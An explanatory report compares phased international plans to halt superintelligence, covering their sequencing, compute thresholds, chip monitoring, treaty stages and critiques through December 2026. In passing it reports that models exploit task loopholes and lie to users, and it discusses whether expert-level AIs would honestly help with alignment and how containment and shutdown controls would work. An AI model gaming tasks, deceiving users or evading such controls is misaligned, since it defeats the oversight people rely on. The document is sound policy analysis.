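# Phased international plans to halt superintelligence and allow beneficial tool AI

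## What do these plans propose, and where did they come from?

Phased plans to halt superintelligence would have governments stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Governments would first pass national laws, then agree a treaty with inspectors and institutions, and finally set up a lasting regime under which controllable AI stays legal. Three such plans have appeared since 2024. ControlAI, a campaign group, published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argued for closing the "gates" to such systems through law and through limits built into chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, contains a draft treaty of fifteen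 articles. A later variant, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), describes a slowdown by the United States and China instead of a halt.

A halt in this sense stops the advance of general AI capabilities towards superintelligence but leaves existing safe uses alone, so it is narrower than a ban on AI. People could keep using the chatbots they already have, and carmakers could keep working on self-driving cars.

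### The terms

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI substantially better than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. As a hypothetical minimum, Aguirre describes many AI systems, each more capable than the best human expert, working together at a hundred times human speed.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across all cognitive tasks. A system that could run a company without help would qualify. Usage varies a good deal. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems at or above the level of top experts, and reads the three letters as autonomy, generality and intelligence. On that reading, the danger comes from combining all three, and a brilliant chess program is harmless because it can only play chess.

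Tool AI is AI that people direct and can switch off, and that does not pursue broad goals on its own. A coding assistant that suggests changes for a programmer to accept or reject is a fair example. The line between tool AI and more autonomous AI is blurry, because a developer can use the same model to build either an assistant like this or an agent that works alone for hours.

Training creates or changes a model. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's "weights", which are billions or trillions of numbers, to improve its score on some task. A chatbot is first trained to predict text. Inference is running the finished model, as when ChatGPT answers a question. A training run is usually measured by its total floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre cites estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If everyone on Earth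 did one calculation every five seconds, without sleeping, a run of roughly that size would take them something like a billion years.

This is why large AI projects are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a chip made for AI work, can perform at most roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one H100 would need more than 600 years to train GPT-4. Training it in three months would take about 2,500 H100s running at full speed, and more in practice, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so 2,500 would cost about $80 million. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of *AI 2040*, points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that most AI chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as power plants produce. Only a few companies design the chips, and only a few factories can make them.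 Algorithms and data have no such physical footprint, and anyone can copy them in minutes.

Training FLOP is a less complete measure of a model's capability than it used to be. Since late 2024, developers have also raised capability by using more computation at inference, which lets a model work longer on each question. A limit on training does not restrict this.

### The argument

The plans differ in almost every detail, but they share a chain of reasoning:

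1. Whoever builds superintelligence, anywhere, endangers everyone, because nobody knows how to keep such a system under control.
2. No developer or state wants to stop alone, since rivals would carry on.
3. The stop therefore has to bind everyone who could build one.
4. The parties do not trust each other, so each must be able to check on the rest.

Scher and colleagues base their case for the opening claim on how AI is trained. An automated process sets an AI's weights, and no one can read the AI's goals from them or edit them by hand to give it a goal. Models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this. They argue that a far more capable system with the same faults could disempower humanity, and that there would be no second attempt. Aguirre agrees about loss of control but adds that even an obedient superintelligence would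 concentrate power in whoever owned it, and that rival states might go to war to prevent that. So a reader who isn't worried about alignment, the problem of making AI do what people want, can still accept the first step.

The reluctance to stop alone is a collective-action problem, in which each party makes a sensible choice for itself but the combined result is one that none of them wants. If a company's leaders put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten whoever wins the race, dropping out while rivals continue would hardly change the danger, and the company would lose the rewards of winning. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has indicated that he takes part because superintelligence would come without him anyway. States face the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A pause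 by both countries, with nobody enforcing it elsewhere, would gain perhaps a couple of years.

How hard it is to secure a halt depends on what governments believe about superintelligence. If a government is convinced that superintelligence would escape anyone's control, it has no reason to build it once the others have stopped, and it needs only assurance that they have. But a government that expects to control superintelligence does best by cheating while everyone else complies. Outsiders can't be sure which view a government holds, and this uncertainty, more than any technical point about chips, makes verification central to the plans.

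### What people dispute

People disagree about how dangerous superintelligence would be. Semafor reported that AI accelerationists, who want faster development, responded to *AI 2040* by dismissing the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. President Trump has spoken of "very negative forces" raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Scher and colleagues, however, cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at everything. The survey is good evidence that the worry is common in the field, but weak evidence about the true probability, because no one has a track record of forecasting such events. Scher and colleagues argue that the exact figure matters little, because governments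 impose strict precautions on the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely.

A narrower disagreement, both among the plans and with the AI laboratories, is over how long alignment will stay unsolved. OpenAI's former Superalignment team aimed to have AI do the alignment research, and Anthropic has pursued a similar idea. If that works, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt it will, because early AGIs may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones may be too dangerous to rely on. *AI 2040* is closer to the laboratories' view, since its slowdown is largely meant to let AI roughly as capable as the best humans work on alignment with safeguards in place.

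Others accept the danger but reject the collective stop, and Scher and colleagues name some of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2024 for racing ahead while slowing down opponents. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, would strengthen defensive technology early. Other proposals would license developers or merge them into one joint project. Supporters of a halt give roughly the same reply to all of these, which is that a regulator, a winning country or a joint laboratory would know no more about controlling superintelligence than anyone else does. This reply depends on the claim that alignment is far from solved.

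Some people who want a stricter halt criticise the reliance on chips. Under the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one commenter objected that controlling data centres would achieve little if researchers published an algorithm efficient enough to make a superhuman AI on modest hardware. A defender of the plan called the objection overstated and pointed to its measures for slowing algorithmic progress, though these do not punish researchers for sharing ideas. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, a 243-fold reduction. They therefore propose restricting some research as well as chips, though they admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

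Finally, there is disagreement about how long a stop should last. Scher and colleagues prepare for decades. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that any such deal weakens over time, because arms treaties collapse, hidden chips keep running, and hardware improves until a dangerous project fits in a university laboratory. On that view, the parties must get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two. This disagreement seems central, and neither side can settle it from experience with AI.

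### From a six-month pause to a draft treaty

The ideas behind the plans came together in 2023, within a few months of ChatGPT's release. On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it. The letter appealed mainly to companies, but called for a government moratorium if they did not act quickly.

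A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, replied in *TIME* that a six-month pause was far too short. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* proposes many of the measures in the later plans. It would cap the computing power anyone may use in training, lower the cap over the years as algorithms improve, track every relevant chip, and use international agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. Governments and militaries would get no exemption. The proposal leaves far less room for useful AI than the later plans do. Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI trained only on problems in biology, and was ready to drop it if it complicated matters.

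Proposals for new institutions came next. In October 2023, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single international laboratory for advanced AI and a moratorium everywhere else. The paper said it did not address whether a moratorium was politically feasible, but it gave a reason to think one could be enforced. The computing-policy researcher Lennart Heim had estimated that fewer than a hundred actors, and probably about thirty, could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

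In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) proposed the same programme to the governments attending Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 (the posted version is dated 2025). Miotti spends much of the paper criticising "responsible scaling policies", the voluntary commitments under which companies test their own models for dangerous abilities. Miotti objected that these policies presume a system is safe until an auditor shows otherwise, and that they let a company drop its promise if a competitor looks reckless enough. Miotti instead wanted a legal cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same number Scher and colleagues later chose for their own prohibition.

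Miotti wrote that paper for ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, and ControlAI's staff produced *A Narrow Path* a year later. Written for policymakers, it sets out a three-phase plan intended to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years and leave the world stable. ControlAI has since turned to campaigning. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* invites any citizen or organisation to press lawmakers for national measures, as groundwork for a treaty.

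Aguirre, who works at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and the Future of Life Institute, first posted a version of the essay in November 2023 and revised it into its present form in March 2025. It is the plan written for general readers, and it opens with a primer on neural networks. It covers what to build in about as much detail as what to forbid.

Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team wrote their draft treaty for specialists. They consider what governments should do if the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is right. They supply treaty text, commentary and precedents for negotiators to use once leaders take an interest, and concede that the political will did not exist when they wrote. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a much shorter text, a statement calling for a prohibition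 on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures.

*AI 2040* appeared in July 2026. Its six named authors are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo (Tremlett, 2026). The group had become known for *AI 2027*, a forecast that things would go badly. The new scenario is a recommendation, told as a year-by-year story in which decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its intended audience is less clear, and a commenter under Tremlett's post wondered whom such documents are for. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis more than persuasion, in the hope that savvier people would turn it into a compelling plan. The document also sketches a longer halt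 called "Plan S". In the debate under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one team member said that Plan S might even be better than the main plan.

### December 2026

AI has advanced a lot since the three halt plans came out. In March 2025 Aguirre could name only one system that might match human experts, and only in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. Their growing role in research matters for MIRI's draft because Scher and colleagues wanted the halt in place before AI could automate AI research.

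Calls to slow down now come from AI companies as well as campaigners. In July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government for ways to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. On 30 November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all appealed for strict limits, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman now accept a good part of the first step in the argument. In a memo quoted in *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of VandeHei and Allen's column, they warn that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding.

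The company heads propose managing the pace of AI development, which falls well short of the halt some legislators want. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), and Representative Greg Casar is pressing for the same ban in the House. AI safety experts quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) object that Amodei's proposed slowdown would still let dangerous progress continue. The industry is divided over a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*), and in mid-September neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act (ABC News, 2026, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*).

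## How does each plan order its phases?

Two of the four plans, from ControlAI and Aguirre, begin with national law. Governments would restrain their own companies first, then build international institutions around those limits. The other two, from the MIRI team and the AI Futures Project, begin with talks on a deal between the United States and China. The order affects how long companies keep building more capable AI before anything stops them, and which limits remain if the other country never joins.

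### Starting at home

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In Phase 0 (Safety), countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions that ControlAI estimates would keep anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. In Phase 1 (Stability), they build an international system so that a rogue developer or rivalry between states doesn't undo the national measures. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), which is mostly scientific work, researchers learn to measure intelligence and predict what an AI will be able to do, and then build powerful AI that people can control.

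Miotti, who founded ControlAI, defended this order in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He argued that prevention comes first because humanity would not survive to learn from its mistakes. Stability comes next because a country that limits itself while others rush ahead will soon question why it should continue. Researchers can begin the scientific work at any time, but ControlAI wants the first two phases in place before anyone uses the results to build much more powerful AI.

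Miotti calls the twenty years a "forcing function". A definite number makes planners ask whether a set of measures would hold that long, instead of whether it would help a bit. Miotti also expects the world to need most of that time to pass safety laws in every major AI country, set up the institutions and lay the scientific foundations. Phases 1 and 2 therefore take place during the twenty years, and if diplomats spend fifteen of them on Phase 1, scientists have five left for Phase 2.

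Aguirre's sequence is more administrative. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre gives an example of a gate closure with two limits, 10²⁷ FLOP for training a model and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running one. The training limit is about fifty times the estimate for GPT-4, and the running limit is the output of roughly 100,000 H100s. The steps are:

1. The US executive branch, citing national security, asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the limit. It starts talks with other countries that host AI development.
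2. Within about a year, a US agency requires developers to register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Chipmakers must build in controls, so that any cluster above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) needs regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing.
3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement. It creates an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes.
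4. The chips' usage data goes straight to the new agency, and the limits it settles with the signatories become law in each country.

During the opening pause, the United States would also tell other governments that it may resume development if they don't take similar steps. This gives it some leverage and makes the pause easier to defend at home, since the country isn't committing to stay paused forever while others advance. But the threat works only if other governments believe the United States would rather race than stay paused, and a president who thought superintelligence would escape anyone's control would gain nothing by racing.

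### Starting with a deal

Most of the document by Scher and colleagues describes the finished agreement. An appendix describes one way to reach it, which they call a "hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

The route has six stages. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders jointly renounce certain uses of AI, such as striking first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Both countries start tracking chips and pay for research on verification. In the second, they open secure channels between senior officials, warn each other before major training runs, and exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential systems. The reports cover each system's capabilities, hardware and data centre locations, but leave out model weights and algorithms. In the third, they negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used. The agreement takes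 effect and the halt begins only in the fourth. The fifth is for solving alignment and problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power, and in the sixth the world builds superintelligence safely.

Scher and colleagues chose stages because arms control has usually developed this way, and because governments can take undemanding steps before they are willing to take demanding ones. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement suggests that a frightening near miss, a surge of public support for regulation, or better understanding among policymakers might change governments' minds.

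In the fourth stage, authorities start monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, every cluster above 1,000 by day 10, and every cluster above 100 by day 100. They have two years to find the rest, down to 16. Each deadline falls shortly before a cluster of that size could finish a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take a little over a day with 10,000 chips, twelve days with 1,000, 117 days with 100, and two years with 16. The largest clusters are an exception, since 100,000 chips would need less than three hours. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want authorities to be monitoring the big sites before the agreement starts. Doing so depends on the chip tracking of the earlier stages.

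*AI 2040* also begins with the two governments. In Astral Codex Ten's account, a series of alarming incidents in the late 2020s convinces a US president that the country can't safely slow down alone. China accepts an offer of joint regulation, partly because it is behind and would benefit from rules that keep the two countries level. The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, track down the existing ones, and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Training pauses while they work out the rules.

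From the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal forbids a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates out of control. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

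In the mid-2030s the ceiling on AI capabilities stops rising, at about the level of the best human experts. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* defines this level more exactly as the point at which AIs would be capable enough for people to hand the work over to them, if the AIs were also aligned. The AIs then spend years on alignment research inside heavily guarded data centres. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few dangerous powers, such as launching nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

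In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo described hundreds of officials in each government talking constantly to their counterparts, rather than a single treaty. Kokotajlo compared this to the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union planned the war together even while the Soviets spied on the American atomic bomb programme.

### The sequences side by side

The plans rarely include formal tests for starting or ending a phase, so some of the conditions below are inferred from what each phase depends on.

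| Plan and phase | What must be true first | What it gives the next phase | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Narrow Path, Phase 0: Safety | Lawmakers in the main AI countries accept the danger | Up to twenty years without superintelligence | International institutions take over prevention |
| A Narrow Path, Phase 1: Stability | National limits are holding | Oversight that survives rivalry | No end date, since oversight continues through Phase 2 |
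| A Narrow Path, Phase 2: Flourishing | No rogue superintelligence, and stable oversight | (final phase) | Nothing: controllable AI is the goal |
| Gate closure, step 1: US pause | The White House sees a national security threat | Time to write rules, and leverage in talks | Licensing replaces it, or Washington lifts it because others refuse to follow |
| Gate closure, step 2: US licensing | An executive order, or an agency with the power to act | A register of training runs, and chips that regulators can control | No end date, since national rules continue under the agreement |
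| Gate closure, step 3: international agreement | China and other chipmaking countries will negotiate | A shared agency and matching national rules | The agency can receive data directly from chips |
| Gate closure, step 4: international enforcement | Working hardware controls in every signatory | (final step) | The agency raises the cap, if developers can prove safety |
| MIRI, stage 1: joint declaration | Enough concern for cheap steps | First chip counts and verification research | Regular disclosure begins |
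| MIRI, stage 2: disclosure | Both sides honour the declaration | Knowledge of each other's systems and data centres | Both sides are ready to discuss limits |
| MIRI, stage 3: negotiation and tests | Leaders will consider binding limits | Treaty text and tested checks | The agreement takes effect |
| MIRI, stage 4: halt | Checks that both sides trust, and a map of large clusters | Time | No end date, since the halt lasts through stage 5 |
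| MIRI, stage 5: preparing for superintelligence | The halt is holding | Solutions to alignment and the main social problems | Leaders agree that building it is safe |
| MIRI, stage 6: superintelligence | Those solutions exist | (final stage) | Nothing: safe superintelligence is the goal |
| AI 2040: deal and chip control | An alarmed US president, and a China that prefers a tie to losing | Known locations for about 98.5% of chips | Each side can audit the other's data centres |
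| AI 2040: rising ceiling | Audits work | AI as capable as top human experts | AI reaches that level |
| AI 2040: pause | Guarded data centres can contain such AI | Aligned AI | People are very confident of the alignment |
| AI 2040: handover, around 2040 | That confidence is justified | (final phase) | Nothing: aligned superintelligence is the goal |

### Who should move first?

Part of the case for national law is that a government can pass it without a rival's consent. Legislators can also vote for a domestic limit without believing that AI policy must involve China. A reader commenting under the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that *AI 2040* assumes much more. By 2028, American leaders would have to believe that a race to superintelligence is under way and that any AI policy must therefore involve Beijing, when most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects.

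Kokotajlo has moved towards this view. Within weeks of publishing a scenario that opens with a bilateral deal, he told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match its rules. He argued that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's.

This is compatible with the six months that Scher and colleagues think an American pause would gain, because a follower can catch up quickly by copying and then slow down when there is nothing new to copy. The time gained depends on how fast Chinese companies would advance once they were ahead, which nobody has been able to observe. If they slowed down a lot, an American halt could gain years, but otherwise it would give up a lead to gain half a year.

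Scher and colleagues worry about the second possibility, so they want both powers to join the halt from the first day. But their order puts the hardest bargaining before any restraint takes effect. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* lists questions that include who keeps the technological lead and who sets the capability thresholds. Friedman thinks the terms most likely to attract China are also the most likely to be unacceptable in Washington. Friedman is criticizing *AI 2040*, but MIRI's third stage would raise most of the same questions, and American and Chinese companies would keep training larger models while diplomats negotiated.

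The two camps disagree about whether a country should stop its own companies before it has a partner, which is a narrower dispute than their labels suggest. ControlAI addresses Phase 0 to multiple countries, and its twenty-year estimate makes little sense if only one of them acts. Scher and colleagues list domestic measures that the United States could take today, though none of them caps training. Laboratories would share information with officials, the government would set up a team to test models, and agencies would plan for AI incidents.

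For the United States, passing a national law first seems better, as long as international talks begin at the same time, as Aguirre proposes. The law would restrain the companies that are furthest ahead, and if Beijing refused to agree, Washington would still have a register of training runs and some control over chips. The argument is much weaker for a country well behind the leaders, because its restraint would hardly delay superintelligence.

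A smaller disagreement is whether institutions or technology should come first. Miotti doesn't want governments to wait for better verification tools. If they decide to act, they can start with in-person inspections and add chips with built-in monitoring later. The AI Futures Project puts more weight on the equipment. Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten that the devices for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to get ready. MIRI's sequence avoids the question by funding verification research in the first stage, years before anyone needs the results, but this works only if the intermediate stages take years.

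### Late and half-finished phases

Phase 0 carries most of the risk in *A Narrow Path*. If only a few countries adopt it, companies elsewhere can keep working toward superintelligence, and the twenty-year halt will last only until they succeed. Better algorithms could also shorten it, which one reader considered the plan's primary weakness. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model of a given capability. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in ten years, which one H100 could supply in two days. The trend may not last that long, but no fixed limit on computation will stay effective for twenty years unless something else slows algorithmic progress. Miotti accepts that computing power is only a proxy for capability.

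If Phase 1 comes late, the national limits have to hold on their own while each government watches the others for cheating. Miotti said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that if cooperation fails altogether, one country has to force the others to stop, and forcing a nuclear power could mean nuclear war. A late Phase 2 is much less serious because people wait longer for powerful tools but superintelligence stays out of reach.

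Aguirre's pause is only a request until the licensing rules give an agency some way to check compliance, so a delay in the second step would leave the world relying on companies' word. The cap also becomes less strict over time. At the same threefold rate, the 10²⁷ FLOP that Aguirre proposed in March 2025 allows nearly seven times as much capability-relevant training in December 2026. In Keep the Future Human's example, the international agency can lower the cap to compensate, but it doesn't exist until the third step, so an American regulator would need the same power from the start. If the negotiations in the third step fail, the United States may lift its pause, and the race would resume with better records of who is training what.

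MIRI's order is the most vulnerable to delay because it halts nothing during its first three stages. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that once someone has trained a model capable of catastrophic harm, governments have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. Their draft concentrates on training, and they say that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. Delay also gives states time to disperse chips and build secret facilities.

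Partial success could be worse than open failure. Two governments could exchange reports and keep a hotline open for years, and take this as evidence that the problem was under control, while their companies approached the point where AI automates AI research. The early stages can make a later deal quicker to conclude. But AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so there is probably not enough time to go through them at the pace of past arms control. It looks more useful to run several of MIRI's stages at once than to complete them one by one.

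*AI 2040* has a tight schedule at the start. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that his median estimate is for AI to fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. If the verification devices take one to two years, a crash programme beginning in December 2026 would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028, leaving at most a year, and possibly no time, before his median date.

The plan also has a second, later deadline. Kokotajlo says the pause at expert level can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, but this is hard to reconcile with the reason for choosing a slowdown. The AI Futures Project assumes that China might hide the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss, and Astral Codex Ten reports the project's calculation that a secret effort using those chips would need somewhat more than a decade to reach its own intelligence explosion. A pause that ran well past 2040 would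 therefore risk giving such an effort enough time to succeed. Kokotajlo also wants the two sides to destroy the data centres built after the deal if it collapses, since otherwise the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

Hidden chips are also a problem for a halt, but a halt doesn't raise the stakes while it lasts. Under *AI 2040*, the later the deal fails, the more capable both sides' AI will be by then.

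### Where the plans end

ControlAI wants AI to remain a tool. Miotti's idea of a good outcome is something like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, extended to most of chemistry and biology. With a mature science of intelligence, developers would know roughly where superintelligence begins and stop well short of it, as engineers build a safety margin into a bridge. The resulting tools would still transform society. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, Miotti says he expects most labour to be automated without superintelligence. He also warns that people could misuse the tools and that whoever controls them could become extremely powerful.

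Aguirre's plan ends in nearly the same state, but it lets the international agency raise the cap if it judges this safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". Today's developers can't offer anything like that for a general AI system, so in practice the cap would stay where it is for a long time.

MIRI's plan ends with building superintelligence, even though the institute is known for opposing it. The halt lasts until people know how to build it safely, however many decades that takes. The AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040*, also ends in superintelligence, but the two plans differ on who should do the alignment research. In MIRI's plan, people do it using no AI more capable than the halt allows, while in *AI 2040*, huge numbers of expert-level AIs do most of it in about ten years.

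Kokotajlo doubts that humans alone could finish the research in a decade. This favours *AI 2040* only if AIs at that level would honestly help. Scher and colleagues doubt that they would, so they prefer a longer wait and accept the greater risk that the agreement breaks down before the research is finished.

The two teams also accept different levels of risk. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out Plan A. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so Plan A would not meet their standard. Kokotajlo compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

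## What would a country do first, on its own?

A government acting alone can ban a kind of AI, make developers apply for licences, count the chips on its territory and test the models its companies build. Of the three halt plans, ControlAI's would start with bans and licences, Aguirre's with a pause followed by licensing, and the MIRI team's mostly with preparations that leave companies free to carry on.

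The plans rarely spell out what a national measure contributes to a later treaty, so much of the last column below is inference.

| Measure | Who must act | What they must do | What a treaty could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Narrow Path: bans | AI developers | Build no superintelligence, and no AI that automates AI research or hacking | A rule that other countries can copy |
| A Narrow Path: proof before use | Companies that run AI | Demonstrate beforehand that it will not use forbidden capabilities | Evidence for inspectors to check |
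| A Narrow Path: licensing | Developers of advanced AI | Obtain a licence | A regulator able to enforce treaty limits at home |
| A Narrow Path: emergency shutdown | Developers and suppliers of computing power | Switch off a model when called on | A practised way to stop a model quickly |
| Gate closure: pause | Companies with US ties or US-made chips | Start no training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP | Leverage over countries that haven't paused |
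| Gate closure: registration | Companies operating in the US | Register every run above 10²⁵ FLOP | A record of who trains what |
| Gate closure: chip controls | Chipmakers and owners of large clusters | Build in controls, report usage, get regular permission to compute | Hardware that can report to an international agency |
| MIRI: chip tracking | Government agencies | Find chips, data centres and smuggling routes | A map of the large clusters |
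| MIRI: information sharing | AI laboratories | Tell officials privately about important advances | Negotiators who know what they are limiting |
| MIRI: assessment team | Government specialists | Test current and planned models by one standard | Trained testers and a proven method |

### Bans and licences

ControlAI has turned the national part of *A Narrow Path* into policy briefs for individual countries. The briefs start with a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence. On its own, this ban would restrain few companies for long. Many laboratories openly aim to build AI that surpasses people at everything, but they could stop saying so and continue the same work. The ban on "precursors", such as automated AI research and hacking, would do more because testers can check for these abilities.

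Critics have objected most to the rule against AIs improving other AIs. One reader thought the rule would be too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful, and doubted that it would prevent many dangers that the plan's other three safety conditions missed. ControlAI replied that Phase 0 applies the rule only to "found systems", meaning AI that software finds by mathematical optimisation, and exempts any code that people write. A critic answered that the rule still covers nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, because training finds a model's weights this way.

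Both have a point. The exemption is a concession to the software industry, since programmers could keep using ordinary hand-written tools to speed up an AI. But it concedes almost nothing to AI laboratories, because the rule would take away something they now use every day, though in 2024 they might easily have managed without it. ControlAI could hardly drop the rule, however, because AI that automates AI research is the most likely way for capabilities to outpace every other limit in the plan.

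The briefs would also require companies to show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. It is unclear how anyone could show this for a general model. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty how an AI will act in situations unlike its training. The requirement would therefore stop most advanced general models if read strictly, and would only mean passing a set of tests if read loosely.

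In an emergency, officials could call on a model's developer or computing provider to shut it down. One reader worried that a company would hesitate because a shutdown is expensive, and suggested letting the regulator shut models down directly, with companies able to sue for damages if it did so needlessly. The same reader then noticed that the plan's proposed controls built into chips would probably give the regulator this ability, so calling on companies would be a stopgap until such chips are common.

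In June 2025, participants in a "red-teaming" sprint with Apart Research, which runs short AI safety research events, looked for weaknesses in the plan. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, Giftson T (2025) reviewed each of the plan's six policies, rewrote definitions that seemed too vague, and judged the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. Giftson T also criticised the licensing framework as inequitable and called for more incentives for states to sign the treaty. Incentives are weak partly because a country in Phase 0 is asked to accept the disadvantages of restraint before there is any treaty to reward it.

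Giftson T found that the plan doesn't prepare for "black swans", rare events that nobody predicts. This seems the most serious complaint about a plan that has to last twenty years. For example, a training method that needed few chips would defeat a licensing system built around large developers. Giftson T proposes oversight that begins when factories make the chips, and a moratorium on general AI until the tools for analysing it catch up. This entry is one participant's careful reading of the plan.

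### A pause, then a register

Aguirre distinguishes AI that governments must prohibit from AI they must manage. *How to not build AGI*, in Keep the Future Human, treats the ban on superintelligence as an international task because developers can usually get around a local ban by moving. The American pause gives governments time to negotiate that ban.

The pause would reach well beyond American companies, because the request in Keep the Future Human goes to any company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips manufactured there. The last condition leaves out most of the leading chips that American companies have designed, because factories in Taiwan made them. To include those chips, a government would have to write "designed" instead of "manufactured".

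A 2023 executive order required a slightly weaker form of registration, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times Aguirre's. President Trump rescinded the order, which shows how easily a later president can undo a register created this way.

The rules for counting FLOP matter as much as the threshold. Aguirre would count every computation that could have affected a model's output, including the training of any other AI that supplied its data. Suppose a company spends 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a large model, then 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP training a smaller one on the large model's answers. Each run is under the cap of 10²⁷, but the smaller model counts as 1.1 × 10²⁷, so it would be illegal. Without this rule, a developer could split one project into several legal ones. The count leaves out failed trials that a person has looked at and discarded.

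Developers would begin with good-faith estimates every quarter and move to cryptographic proof attached to each output. The chip controls would also get stricter over time. Besides requiring regular permission to compute, they could block a chip from connecting to any chip outside an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. Manufacturers could add many of these controls to existing chips through software updates, but lasting controls would need new generations of hardware, so a one-year deadline would probably produce only the weaker software controls.

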